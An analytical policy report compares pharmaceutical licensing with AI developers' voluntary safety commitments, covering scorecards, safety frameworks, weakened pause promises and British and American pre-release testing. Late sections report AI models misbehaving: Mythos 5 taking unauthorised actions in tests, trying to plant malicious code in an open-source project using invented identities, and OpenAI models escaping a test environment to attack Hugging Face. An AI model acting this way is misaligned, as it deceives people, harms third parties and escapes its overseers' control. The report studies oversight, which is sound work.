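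So the licence itself can't have caused Gilead's offer, but the prospect of one could have. Officials had been preparing the licence openly enough for Rahman and other campaigners to learn of it in November 2016, and Gilead knew too. Pink Sheet's *Gilead Cornered Into Expanding Access To HIV, Hep C Drugs in Malaysia* (2017) presents the offer as a response to the threat, and the trade publication also reported that Gilead had asked American trade officials to help stop the licence.

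It is less certain that Gilead was reacting to the Cabinet's decision. Rahman wrote on 24 August, citing unnamed sources, that the Cabinet had approved the licence only recently, but the ministry's timeline doesn't show whether the approval came before Gilead's letter of 22 August.

Gilead also added three other countries at the same time, and Rahman mentions campaigns across the four countries against Gilead's patents and its exclusive rights over trial data. Malaysia's threat probably affected Gilead's decision, but the campaigns may also have contributed.

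Malaysia granted a compulsory licence for generic sofosbuvir despite Gilead's offer of a voluntary one. Gilead's licence would have allowed it to buy only from certain manufacturers (Health Policy Watch, *Malaysia Grants Compulsory Licence For Generic Sofosbuvir Despite Gilead Licence*). Campaigners quoted in Make Medicines Affordable's *Malaysia paves the way for compulsory licensing on hepatitis C medicines* (2017) saw the offer as an attempt to block the compulsory licence.

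If that was the aim, the offer came too late. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies can offer less than a law would require because citizens would have to pay for a campaign to get the law. By August 2017 Malaysia had spent 20 months preparing its licence, so it had already done much of the comparable work and had less reason to settle for a weaker offer.

It still faced opposition. Gilead requested a hearing, which ended without agreement, according to WIPO's *Right of Government Section 84 of the Patent Act 1983*. American industry groups asked the US government to put Malaysia on a list of the worst offenders against intellectual property. The government declined in 2018 but announced a special review of the country. By 2019 the health ministry was also planning to buy generics made under voluntary licences, so Malaysia had both routes to the drug.

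During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the United States itself threatened to use a law that lets the government buy generic copies of patented drugs. Douglass and colleagues report that the manufacturer quickly agreed to negotiate a lower price.

### Covid-19 treatments and vaccines

Drug companies licensed several Covid-19 treatments soon after they became available. Gilead licensed remdesivir, a hospital infusion, to generic makers in May 2020. In late 2021 Merck licensed its pill molnupiravir through the Pool for 105 countries, and Pfizer licensed the main ingredient of Paxlovid for 95. The Japanese company Shionogi licensed a third pill in 2022. These deals again mostly excluded richer countries, and Pfizer's also excluded Brazil and China.

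Vaccine makers shared much less. A skilled chemist can usually copy a pill once the law allows it, but a vaccine manufacturer also needs know-how, such as the settings for each production step and help from people who have done it before. Early in the pandemic, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2021) warned in *Intellectual Property Rights and Access in Crisis* that permission to use a patent might not be enough without this know-how.

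In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic. But Moderna, Pfizer and Pfizer's partner BioNTech did not share their manufacturing methods with the South African centre that the WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool helped set up to teach vaccine production. Scientists there had to work from published information, and made their first laboratory batches in early 2022.

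AstraZeneca taught other manufacturers it had chosen, including the Serum Institute of India, to make its COVID-19 vaccine. The Serum Institute made more than a billion doses. AstraZeneca had less revenue to protect because it had agreed with Oxford University, whose scientists invented the vaccine, not to profit from it during the pandemic.

In May 2020 the WHO launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool, through which companies could share patents, data and know-how for any COVID-19 product. The leading vaccine makers did not join, and most contributions came from public research bodies in Spain and the United States. The first vaccine manufacturer to contribute was Medigen of Taiwan, in August 2023, three months after the WHO declared the emergency over. In 2024 the WHO replaced the scheme with one that also covers other diseases.

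Governments' powers may explain part of the difference between pills and vaccines. A government can override the patent on a pill and buy it elsewhere, but it can't easily force a foreign company's engineers to train a competitor. Governments rarely used their power to override patents. Mermelstein and Stevens counted two compulsory licences for Covid-19 treatments by December 2021. Vaccine makers also had more to lose by sharing their methods, because a competitor could use them to make other products.

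### Lenacapavir and the pandemic agreement

Gilead moved faster with lenacapavir, an injection that protects against HIV for six months. In October 2024, before any regulator had approved the drug for prevention, Gilead licensed it royalty-free to six generic makers for 120 mostly low- and lower-middle-income countries. It negotiated these licences directly rather than through the Medicines Patent Pool. In September 2025, health organisations and two of the generic makers announced a price of about $40 a year, starting in 2027. Gilead's list price in the United States was more than $28,000 a year.

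Gilead's licences excluded Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although people in all four countries had taken part in the trials. The company had become quicker to license in the ten years since sofosbuvir, but it still kept larger middle-income markets for itself.

The WHO's pandemic agreement, which its member states adopted in May 2025, doesn't force companies to share know-how, so a vaccine maker could still keep its methods secret in another pandemic. Governments agreed to promote sharing on terms that companies accept willingly. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would also make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. But the details depend on an annex that governments were still negotiating in early 2026, and countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is adopted.

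### How far the comparison with AI holds

A drug company gives up little revenue when it licenses a medicine for countries that could not pay its usual price. The licence helps protect the rest of its revenue by specifying where the copies may go, and different packaging makes smuggled pills easier to spot. AI developers can't restrict who sees a published evaluation. If it shows that a model can help someone plan an attack, the developer's largest customers can read it as easily as researchers can.

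Licensing a medicine also reveals nothing embarrassing about it, whereas an evaluation may show that an AI developer's product is dangerous. Drug companies have been much less willing to publish unfavourable trial results than to share patents, as the unpublished antidepressant trials showed. Their record on licensing is therefore a poor guide to whether AI developers will publish unfavourable evaluation results.

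Private access to an AI model is more like a licence, because the developer can choose who gets it and require them to keep their findings confidential. If the comparison holds, developers should be more willing to give a few testers private access than to publish what those testers find.

Medicine licences are also easier to check than AI testing agreements. The Medicines Patent Pool publishes its licences in full, so anyone can see which countries they cover. Many agreements between AI developers and testers are confidential, and even a published one wouldn't show how thorough the testing was. In both fields, the number of agreements can be a misleading measure of progress. Galasso and Schankerman found that licences became far more common without a comparable rise in the number of medicines on sale. AI developers could likewise sign many testing agreements that rarely change a release.

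Patent licences tend to last for years, so supply is more dependable once a company has agreed to one. But AI developers release new models every few months and can decide each time whether to let outsiders test them.

The biggest difference is what a government can do when a company refuses. Malaysia could buy sofosbuvir from another manufacturer, but no other supplier can provide access to a developer's unreleased model. A government could test the model after release, as any customer can, but by then the public would already be exposed to its dangers. Testing before release therefore needs the company's cooperation, as sharing vaccine know-how does. A law could require that cooperation, but the threat of such a law will have little effect unless the government has the staff and legal powers to enforce it.

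Public rankings may put pressure on companies where governments can't. The Access to Medicine Index has compared large drug companies since 2008, and companies can earn credit for licensing their drugs. Mermelstein and Stevens cite its estimate that companies had plans for supplying poorer countries with fewer than half of existing patented essential medicines, so large gaps remained after more than a decade of rankings. Galasso and Schankerman suggest that companies may license drugs in unprofitable markets partly to improve their public image, but they didn't test whether rankings or publicity caused any particular licence. A ranking of AI developers would also be harder to compile, because the number of safety reports a company publishes is weak evidence of how well it tested its models.

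## Scorecards of AI developers against their own promises

Several groups of researchers have tried to rank AI developers. They rely mostly on what companies publish, so they can more easily tell when a document is missing than when a company ran a test carelessly.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased models from theft, and publish reports on their models' abilities and safety tests.

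The White House attached no penalties to the commitments and set up no system for monitoring the companies. To find out what the companies had done, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reported its safety evaluations. It scored all 16 companies using only what they had published by the end of 2024.

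OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%). The average was 52% in the published abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper and 53% in its text. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every area of risk listed in the commitments.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17%. (A higher average of 23% also appears in the paper. The difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores.)

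Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the group through which companies warn one another of threats, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than those that signed in September, by 69% to 45%. These are nearly the same finding, because the July group consisted of the Forum's six members and one other company, Inflection, which scored 37%. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether joining the Forum or signing early mattered more, or whether either made a company more careful. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers scored higher because their business practices were a better fit for the commitments.

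### When missing evidence counts as failure

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator whenever they couldn't find adequate public evidence, even though only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore have an excellent programme against theft by its own staff, keep quiet about it for security reasons, and score the same as a company with no programme.

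Wang and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that the companies made their promises publicly and could raise their scores by publishing more. They also point out that at least one company had met each security indicator, so some disclosure must be possible without helping thieves.

The rule still makes secretive companies look worse than they may be. In a later scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that eight of 13 companies disclosed how they protected their weights, and attributed the improvement partly to companies publishing new information in response to the index. Some companies that earlier scored zero probably had protections they hadn't disclosed, although companies may also have improved their security in the meantime.

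Other scores were too generous. Companies averaged 92% on a commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, but eight of the 16 automatically received all four points because they made no models that produced either. Apple's total score across all commitments was also four points.

Vague promises made scoring harder. The companies had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, without saying what that involved. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores. The companies also interpreted the promises in their own ways. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues were looking for information shared beyond what was already public.

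### Reporting on risks

The Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, whether or not they promised to disclose it. The indicators cover training data, computing power and how models are used, as well as safety.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. IBM was the only one to publish the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

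Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish good capability results because these attract customers, whereas results about risks might help someone sue them. In the experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders similarly revealed good news and withheld bad news.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues changed the test, so the fall isn't good evidence that companies became less open. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and some of the others became stricter. The researchers also assessed several companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 a year earlier.

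Some companies have clearly withdrawn information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. It was still relatively open, with the third-highest score, whereas the health plans that stopped publishing did so after poor results.

IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may want detailed information because they take on some of the risk when they build products with a model. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as business-focused, scored only 39. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all had middling scores. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

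A high score also takes effort. Companies that replied to their initial scores with corrections and new disclosures raised them by almost 10 points on average.

### What companies' safety frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 12 that companies had published. Six other companies, including Mistral, had promised a framework but not produced one.

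The reviewers scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The reviewers acknowledge that they set an ambitious standard for a young industry. But a company that copied its peers' best-scoring provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more than they did.

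None of the 12 companies promised to let external evaluators report their findings without interference. This doesn't show that any company suppressed a finding, and an evaluator might still negotiate that freedom in a private contract. But someone who reads only the frameworks has no reason to assume that evaluators can publish unfavorable findings.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the wording of the frameworks, so a company could score well for promises it breaks, or badly because it leaves some of what it does out of its framework. Most of the reviewers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

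Two companies revised their frameworks during the review, and both made some of their promises weaker:

- xAI's draft of February 2025 committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, it wrote only that it "may" give outside red-teamers or government agencies fuller versions of what it publishes.
- Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its framework, but replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". It had also promised that its written arguments for a model's safety "will be updated" as new tests came in, and changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

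Neither company clearly explained these changes. Stelling and colleagues note that a company might have had good reasons, or might have kept its internal practice the same. They suggest that companies publish a log of changes with the reason for each, because readers can't otherwise tell.

### Grades from an advocacy group

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stronger action on the risks of advanced AI. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

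The institute openly aims to put pressure on companies' reputations. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the experts share the institute's serious concerns about AI. Each expert also decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether one strict grader lowered a company's grade.

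The four lowest-ranked companies were the only ones that didn't answer the institute's survey. They may have had little good practice to report, but the experts also had less evidence about them.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It argued that businesses that download its models can add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the models. The second point has some merit, because a researcher with a model's weights can test it without asking the developer for access. But releasing the weights doesn't show which tests Mistral ran before release, and it doesn't replace the framework that Mistral promised in Seoul.

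The four scorecards measure different things, so their scores aren't comparable.

| Scorecard | What it measures | Companies | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of meeting the White House commitments | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure about models and company practices | 13 | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 out of 100 |
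| Stelling and colleagues | The wording of safety frameworks | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' judgement of safety practices | 9 | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

Anthropic came first or second on both measures, scoring 80% on the White House commitments but only 34% for its framework. It had met most of a short list of loosely worded promises, but its framework fell far short of what the reviewers would expect in aviation. Meta's framework scored one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind's, but the Future of Life Institute's experts graded Google DeepMind well above Meta.

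### Late and missing system cards

Annual scorecards are too slow to help someone decide whether to use a model on its release day. That person needs the system card, but since 2025 several important models have come out without one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and described it as its most intelligent model, but didn't publish a system card until mid-April. Google said this was because the release was experimental, but the public could already use the model, and within days Google was offering it free. Wan and colleagues assessed Gemini 2.5 for their index, and Google was not among the four companies they credited with reporting risk tests at release.

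OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. This may have been consistent with the version of the White House promise that OpenAI signed, which covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market. OpenAI's explanation depended on a label it had chosen itself, much as Calder skipped a test by calling its update minor.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and published one in August. Its draft framework had included a promise to share test results and specific limits on dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded those limits in tests of its hacking ability. xAI left the limits out of the final framework, which it published the month after Grok 4's release.

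A developer can also publish a system card but leave out something it promised. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish. These included assessments of "loss of control", the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. OpenAI seems to have published a system card, because Astra appears in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a set of trading cards based on developers' own reports. If so, the complaint is about what the card left out.

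The accusation could have legal consequences, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

### Promises to pause

Keeping a promise to pause can hurt a developer far more than keeping a promise to publish, because the developer must stop work on its most valuable product while its rivals continue.

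Even the strongest of these promises left companies much freedom. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its policy on stopping development when its safeguards weren't good enough. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached its highest level of danger, but didn't say whether it would withdraw models already in use. Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not apply if a rival's model could do the same. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down, which didn't oblige it to do so.

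In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promises to pause regardless of what other developers do. By June, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such promises. The institute's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts.

Companies defend these changes mainly by pointing to their rivals. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. It had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce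 any adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's revised framework also lets it consider how much risk a model would add beyond the risk from models competitors have already released.

This reasoning can make sense for each company and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose two developers both start at 10 units of risk, and each allows itself to release a model one unit riskier than the other's latest. The first releases a model at 11, the second responds with 12, and the first moves to 13. After ten releases the risk has doubled to 20, although no release added more than one unit to what was already available. Contributions in the public goods games declined in a similar way when each player gave slightly less than the others.

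A promise that depends on rivals isn't always worse than an unconditional one. A company could commit to holding back as long as its rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is how restraint lasts at moderate levels of risk. But the clauses in these frameworks mostly let a company do less when its rivals do less, without requiring it to match more careful rivals. They also let the company judge for itself what its rivals are doing.

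Anthropic published a long explanation of its decision, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind when they revised their frameworks. The explanation let outsiders judge Anthropic's reasons, but anyone who had counted on the company to pause alone could no longer rely on that.

### Whether the promises made a difference

Scorecards record what companies publish, but they can't show whether companies published it because of a promise. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had signed the White House commitments, so the study couldn't compare them with companies that hadn't. Companies would probably have done some of what earned them points even without the commitments. For example, they had good commercial reasons to report what their models could do.

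Adding companies that hadn't signed wouldn't solve the problem, because the companies that signed may already have been different before they did. In the Transparency Index, companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice scored 11 points higher on average than those that hadn't. But Wan and colleagues believe the code was too new to have affected how much companies disclosed. The more open companies were probably more willing to sign.

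Some companies that never signed the White House commitments also disclosed a lot. Two of them, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored higher on the index than every company that had signed except IBM.

A better study would score the same companies on the same questions before and after they made a promise, and compare them with companies that never made that promise. King and Lenox had the data to do this for Responsible Care. The Transparency Index couldn't be used this way, because its first edition came out in October 2023, three months after the first companies signed the White House commitments, and most of its indicators have changed since.

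## Government testing of AI models before release

Government testers can check a model themselves instead of relying on what its developer publishes. But British and American testers have depended on developers' consent since 2023, and in September 2026 a leading developer released a model without giving it to the British testers.

### The first agreements

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that governments and leading AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. His government published a short statement by the summit's chair but never published detailed terms. Outsiders didn't know which models a company had to hand over, how early, or whether testers could examine a model with its safeguards off.

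In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving AISI access, and that Anthropic had done the same in March. Only London-based Google DeepMind had allowed something close to pre-release testing. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-release testing was a good idea but very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, objected to having to satisfy a separate tester in every country and said that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Without published terms, outsiders could not tell whether any of these companies had broken a commitment.

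Access improved within months. Anthropic gave AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, now CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results. They reported that both institutes could often get past the upgraded Claude's built-in safeguards, an unflattering finding. But that report appeared about four weeks after the model's release, and the report on o1 appeared about two weeks after o1's release.

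Government tests have also led to fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take control of that computer during a session. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering a requirement that new models be cleared before release. The companies can't have negotiated the agreements in a day, but they may have expected the White House to consider such a requirement.

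Government testing depends on the government as well as on AI developers. CAISI's director had only just replaced someone who reportedly lost the job after four days, and the institute had earlier expected to shift its focus from safety towards speeding up AI.

### The White House framework

A second American arrangement followed in June, when the White House issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. The head of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The order does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

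Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline and kept it private, although the document itself isn't classified. Outsiders know about it mostly through unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes a review of nearly finished models in a secure setting, where even the developer's staff would have limited access. The review appears to exclude models with freely available weights, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

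It isn't clear which companies have joined the arrangement. Nolan writes that those at a White House meeting on 4 August, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. But the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Without a list of members or of the models covered, outsiders can't count the companies that break their promises, as they could with those that promised a safety framework in Seoul and never published one.

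Taking part is voluntary, but by August the companies had good reason to fear refusing. In June the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities, and its more widely available counterpart, Fable 5, over concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. To end the dispute, it tightened the safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

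The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI agreed. Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies volunteer more when the threat of a law is credible. The American government had gone further than threatening a law and used one of its existing powers. That should make developers' cooperation more dependable while the threat lasts, but only for the government that can make the threat.

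### The Mythos 5.1 case

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The model has relaxed safeguards and is meant for vetted specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic did not give AISI access before the release, although comparable American organisations had access. The Financial Times, which first reported this, described it as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

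At almost the same time, OpenAI let AISI test a rival model, GPT-6 Astra, before releasing it to the public on 3 September. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "critical". The sensitivity of such models therefore can't by itself explain why AISI received Astra but not Mythos 5.1.

The European Union had waited even longer. The European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos on 1 June, PPC Land reports. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing only in September, and it received Mythos 5 when Mythos 5.1 was already out. The export restrictions fell within those three months and may account for part of the delay.

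On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The two companies had released three more models two days earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | AISI publishes a test of an early Mythos model, the first to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a network |
| June | The US restricts exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
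| July | The US lifts the restrictions on Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after AISI has tested it |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed it |
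| 12 October | The British government says AISI will keep its early access |

Public reports don't establish whether AISI received any of the three models of 22 September before their release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that it would not, but neither company confirmed this. Public reports also don't establish whether Anthropic gave AISI its later models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, before release. The reversal restored permission to share models, but this isn't evidence that a developer has shared any particular one.

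### Competing explanations

Anthropic never publicly explained its decision. It may have been a single exception, since AISI had tested Anthropic's earlier models and was still testing OpenAI's. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested checking whether AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before release. Before anyone could check, the White House's request made a single exception look much less likely.

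British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He said a British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". Preston Byrne, a lawyer, instead blamed Britain's regulation of online speech.

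The White House's request supports the idea that politics mattered, though it is evidence of the government's role more than the companies'. A senior official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had written that it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1. AISI's test of Astra is consistent with this policy if American officials had already finished reviewing that model, but nobody has said whether they had.

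Another possible explanation, for which there is little evidence, is that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish AISI for criticism. In late July AISI had caught models misbehaving during its tests, and Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the incidents. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't linked its decision to those findings. Anthropic also carried out its own analysis of why the model misbehaved. OpenAI appeared in the findings too and still gave AISI its next major model.

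Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", so governments should make independent testing mandatory. This conclusion doesn't depend on why Anthropic refused AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because AISI had no right to the model and so could not insist.

### Why the home government comes first

A developer's home government can hurt it more than a foreign one can. Suppose an export order would cost a developer $400 million in sales, and ignoring a White House request to turn AISI away would make such an order 10 percentage points more likely. Ignoring the request then has an expected cost of $40 million. Turning AISI away would lose the developer some goodwill in Britain, which is hard to put a dollar figure on but is probably worth much less. The developer can therefore value AISI's work and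 still comply with the request.

The home government also has a security reason to test a model first. A test may reveal that the model can break into widely used software, and officials will want to protect their own systems before more people can use it. Each additional tester slightly raises the risk of a leak.

When American officials test a model first, the ally can be left with no time to test it, even if nobody intends to exclude it. If a developer has a model ready 40 days before launch and American officials use their full 30 days, AISI has 10 days. If the model is ready only 30 days before launch, AISI has no time unless the developer postpones the release. The executive order makes this more likely, because its 30 days run before the developer shares the model with any other trusted partner. In August, it was unclear whether a foreign government could count as such a partner, according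 to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The two governments could avoid this by testing together, as they did in 2024, and a joint test might also be better. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The United States also loses something by keeping AISI out, because American users benefit when a developer fixes a flaw that AISI finds.

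### How government testing does on the five tests

Developers supplied AISI with models for much of this period. In July 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Less than two months later, AISI did not receive Anthropic's newest restricted model before release. CAISI has agreements with five developers, but not with Meta.

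AISI can test models much more completely than the evaluator that the invented company Calder hired. In its July tests, it gave models internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The White House framework is narrower because the order's classified tests measure hacking ability, so they could miss a model that is unremarkable at hacking but dangerous in biology. Because developers submit nearly finished models, the review also comes too late to catch problems in versions that their own staff have already been using.

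Even when testers have good access, their tests can come too late. Those July tests produced some of AISI's most worrying findings, but Mythos 5 was already in use by then. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, the model tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

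AISI published those findings within about two weeks, and in October it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did (AISI 2026). So there is no sign that losing access to Mythos 5.1 made AISI more cautious. But AISI needs an invitation to test each new model, so it has the same reason to be lenient as an evaluator that hopes to be rehired, even if no developer can block its reports. Americans may learn less from their own government's tests, because the benchmarks are classified and the executive order provides for nondisclosure requirements.

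Government testing did worst on persistence. A single White House request put AISI's access to two developers in doubt, and Britain had to lobby to get the request withdrawn. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Narayan was "very confident" in October that AISI could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

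### Whether Britain should require testing

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but in office it has kept testing voluntary. Narayan defended voluntary testing in July 2026 but declined to rule out a law. When the Mythos 5.1 story broke, a government spokesperson responded that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested Astra the week before.

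The government can fairly argue that AISI has learned a great deal without a law. Developers have let it test models with safeguards off. A company forced to cooperate might do only the minimum. Britain also accounts for only about 3% of the world economy, so a developer facing a strict British rule might release its models there later or not at all.

But in July the argument for leaving testing voluntary rested partly on AISI already having access to models, and the events of September showed how quickly it could lose that access. A legal duty would also have helped Britain in its talks with Washington. If developers couldn't sell a new model in Britain until AISI had tested it, any American request to keep the model from AISI would have delayed American companies' sales, giving the White House a commercial reason to let the tests go ahead. A bill in the US Senate would go further and make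 access to models compulsory in the developers' home country.

A British law requiring developers to hand over for testing only the models they sell in Britain might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations. To cover such a model, the law would have to apply to any developer that does business in Britain, whichever models it sells there. Even then, Britain could only fine the developer or restrict its business, and an American export order could still stop the developer from handing the model over.

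Parliament would also have to decide what developers must submit. eWeek points out that a law could cover only the underlying model or the complete agent, including its tools, passwords and internet connection. The choice matters because the most serious incident in July involved an agent that could look up real people online and contact them. Testing the same model without those tools could not have produced that behaviour.

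## Independent evaluators with access inside AI companies

A government tester can examine a finished model with all its tools and still learn little about how the developer's own staff use it. Serious problems can start with that internal use, often long before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is not a neutral source, since it is an evaluator that wants more access, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

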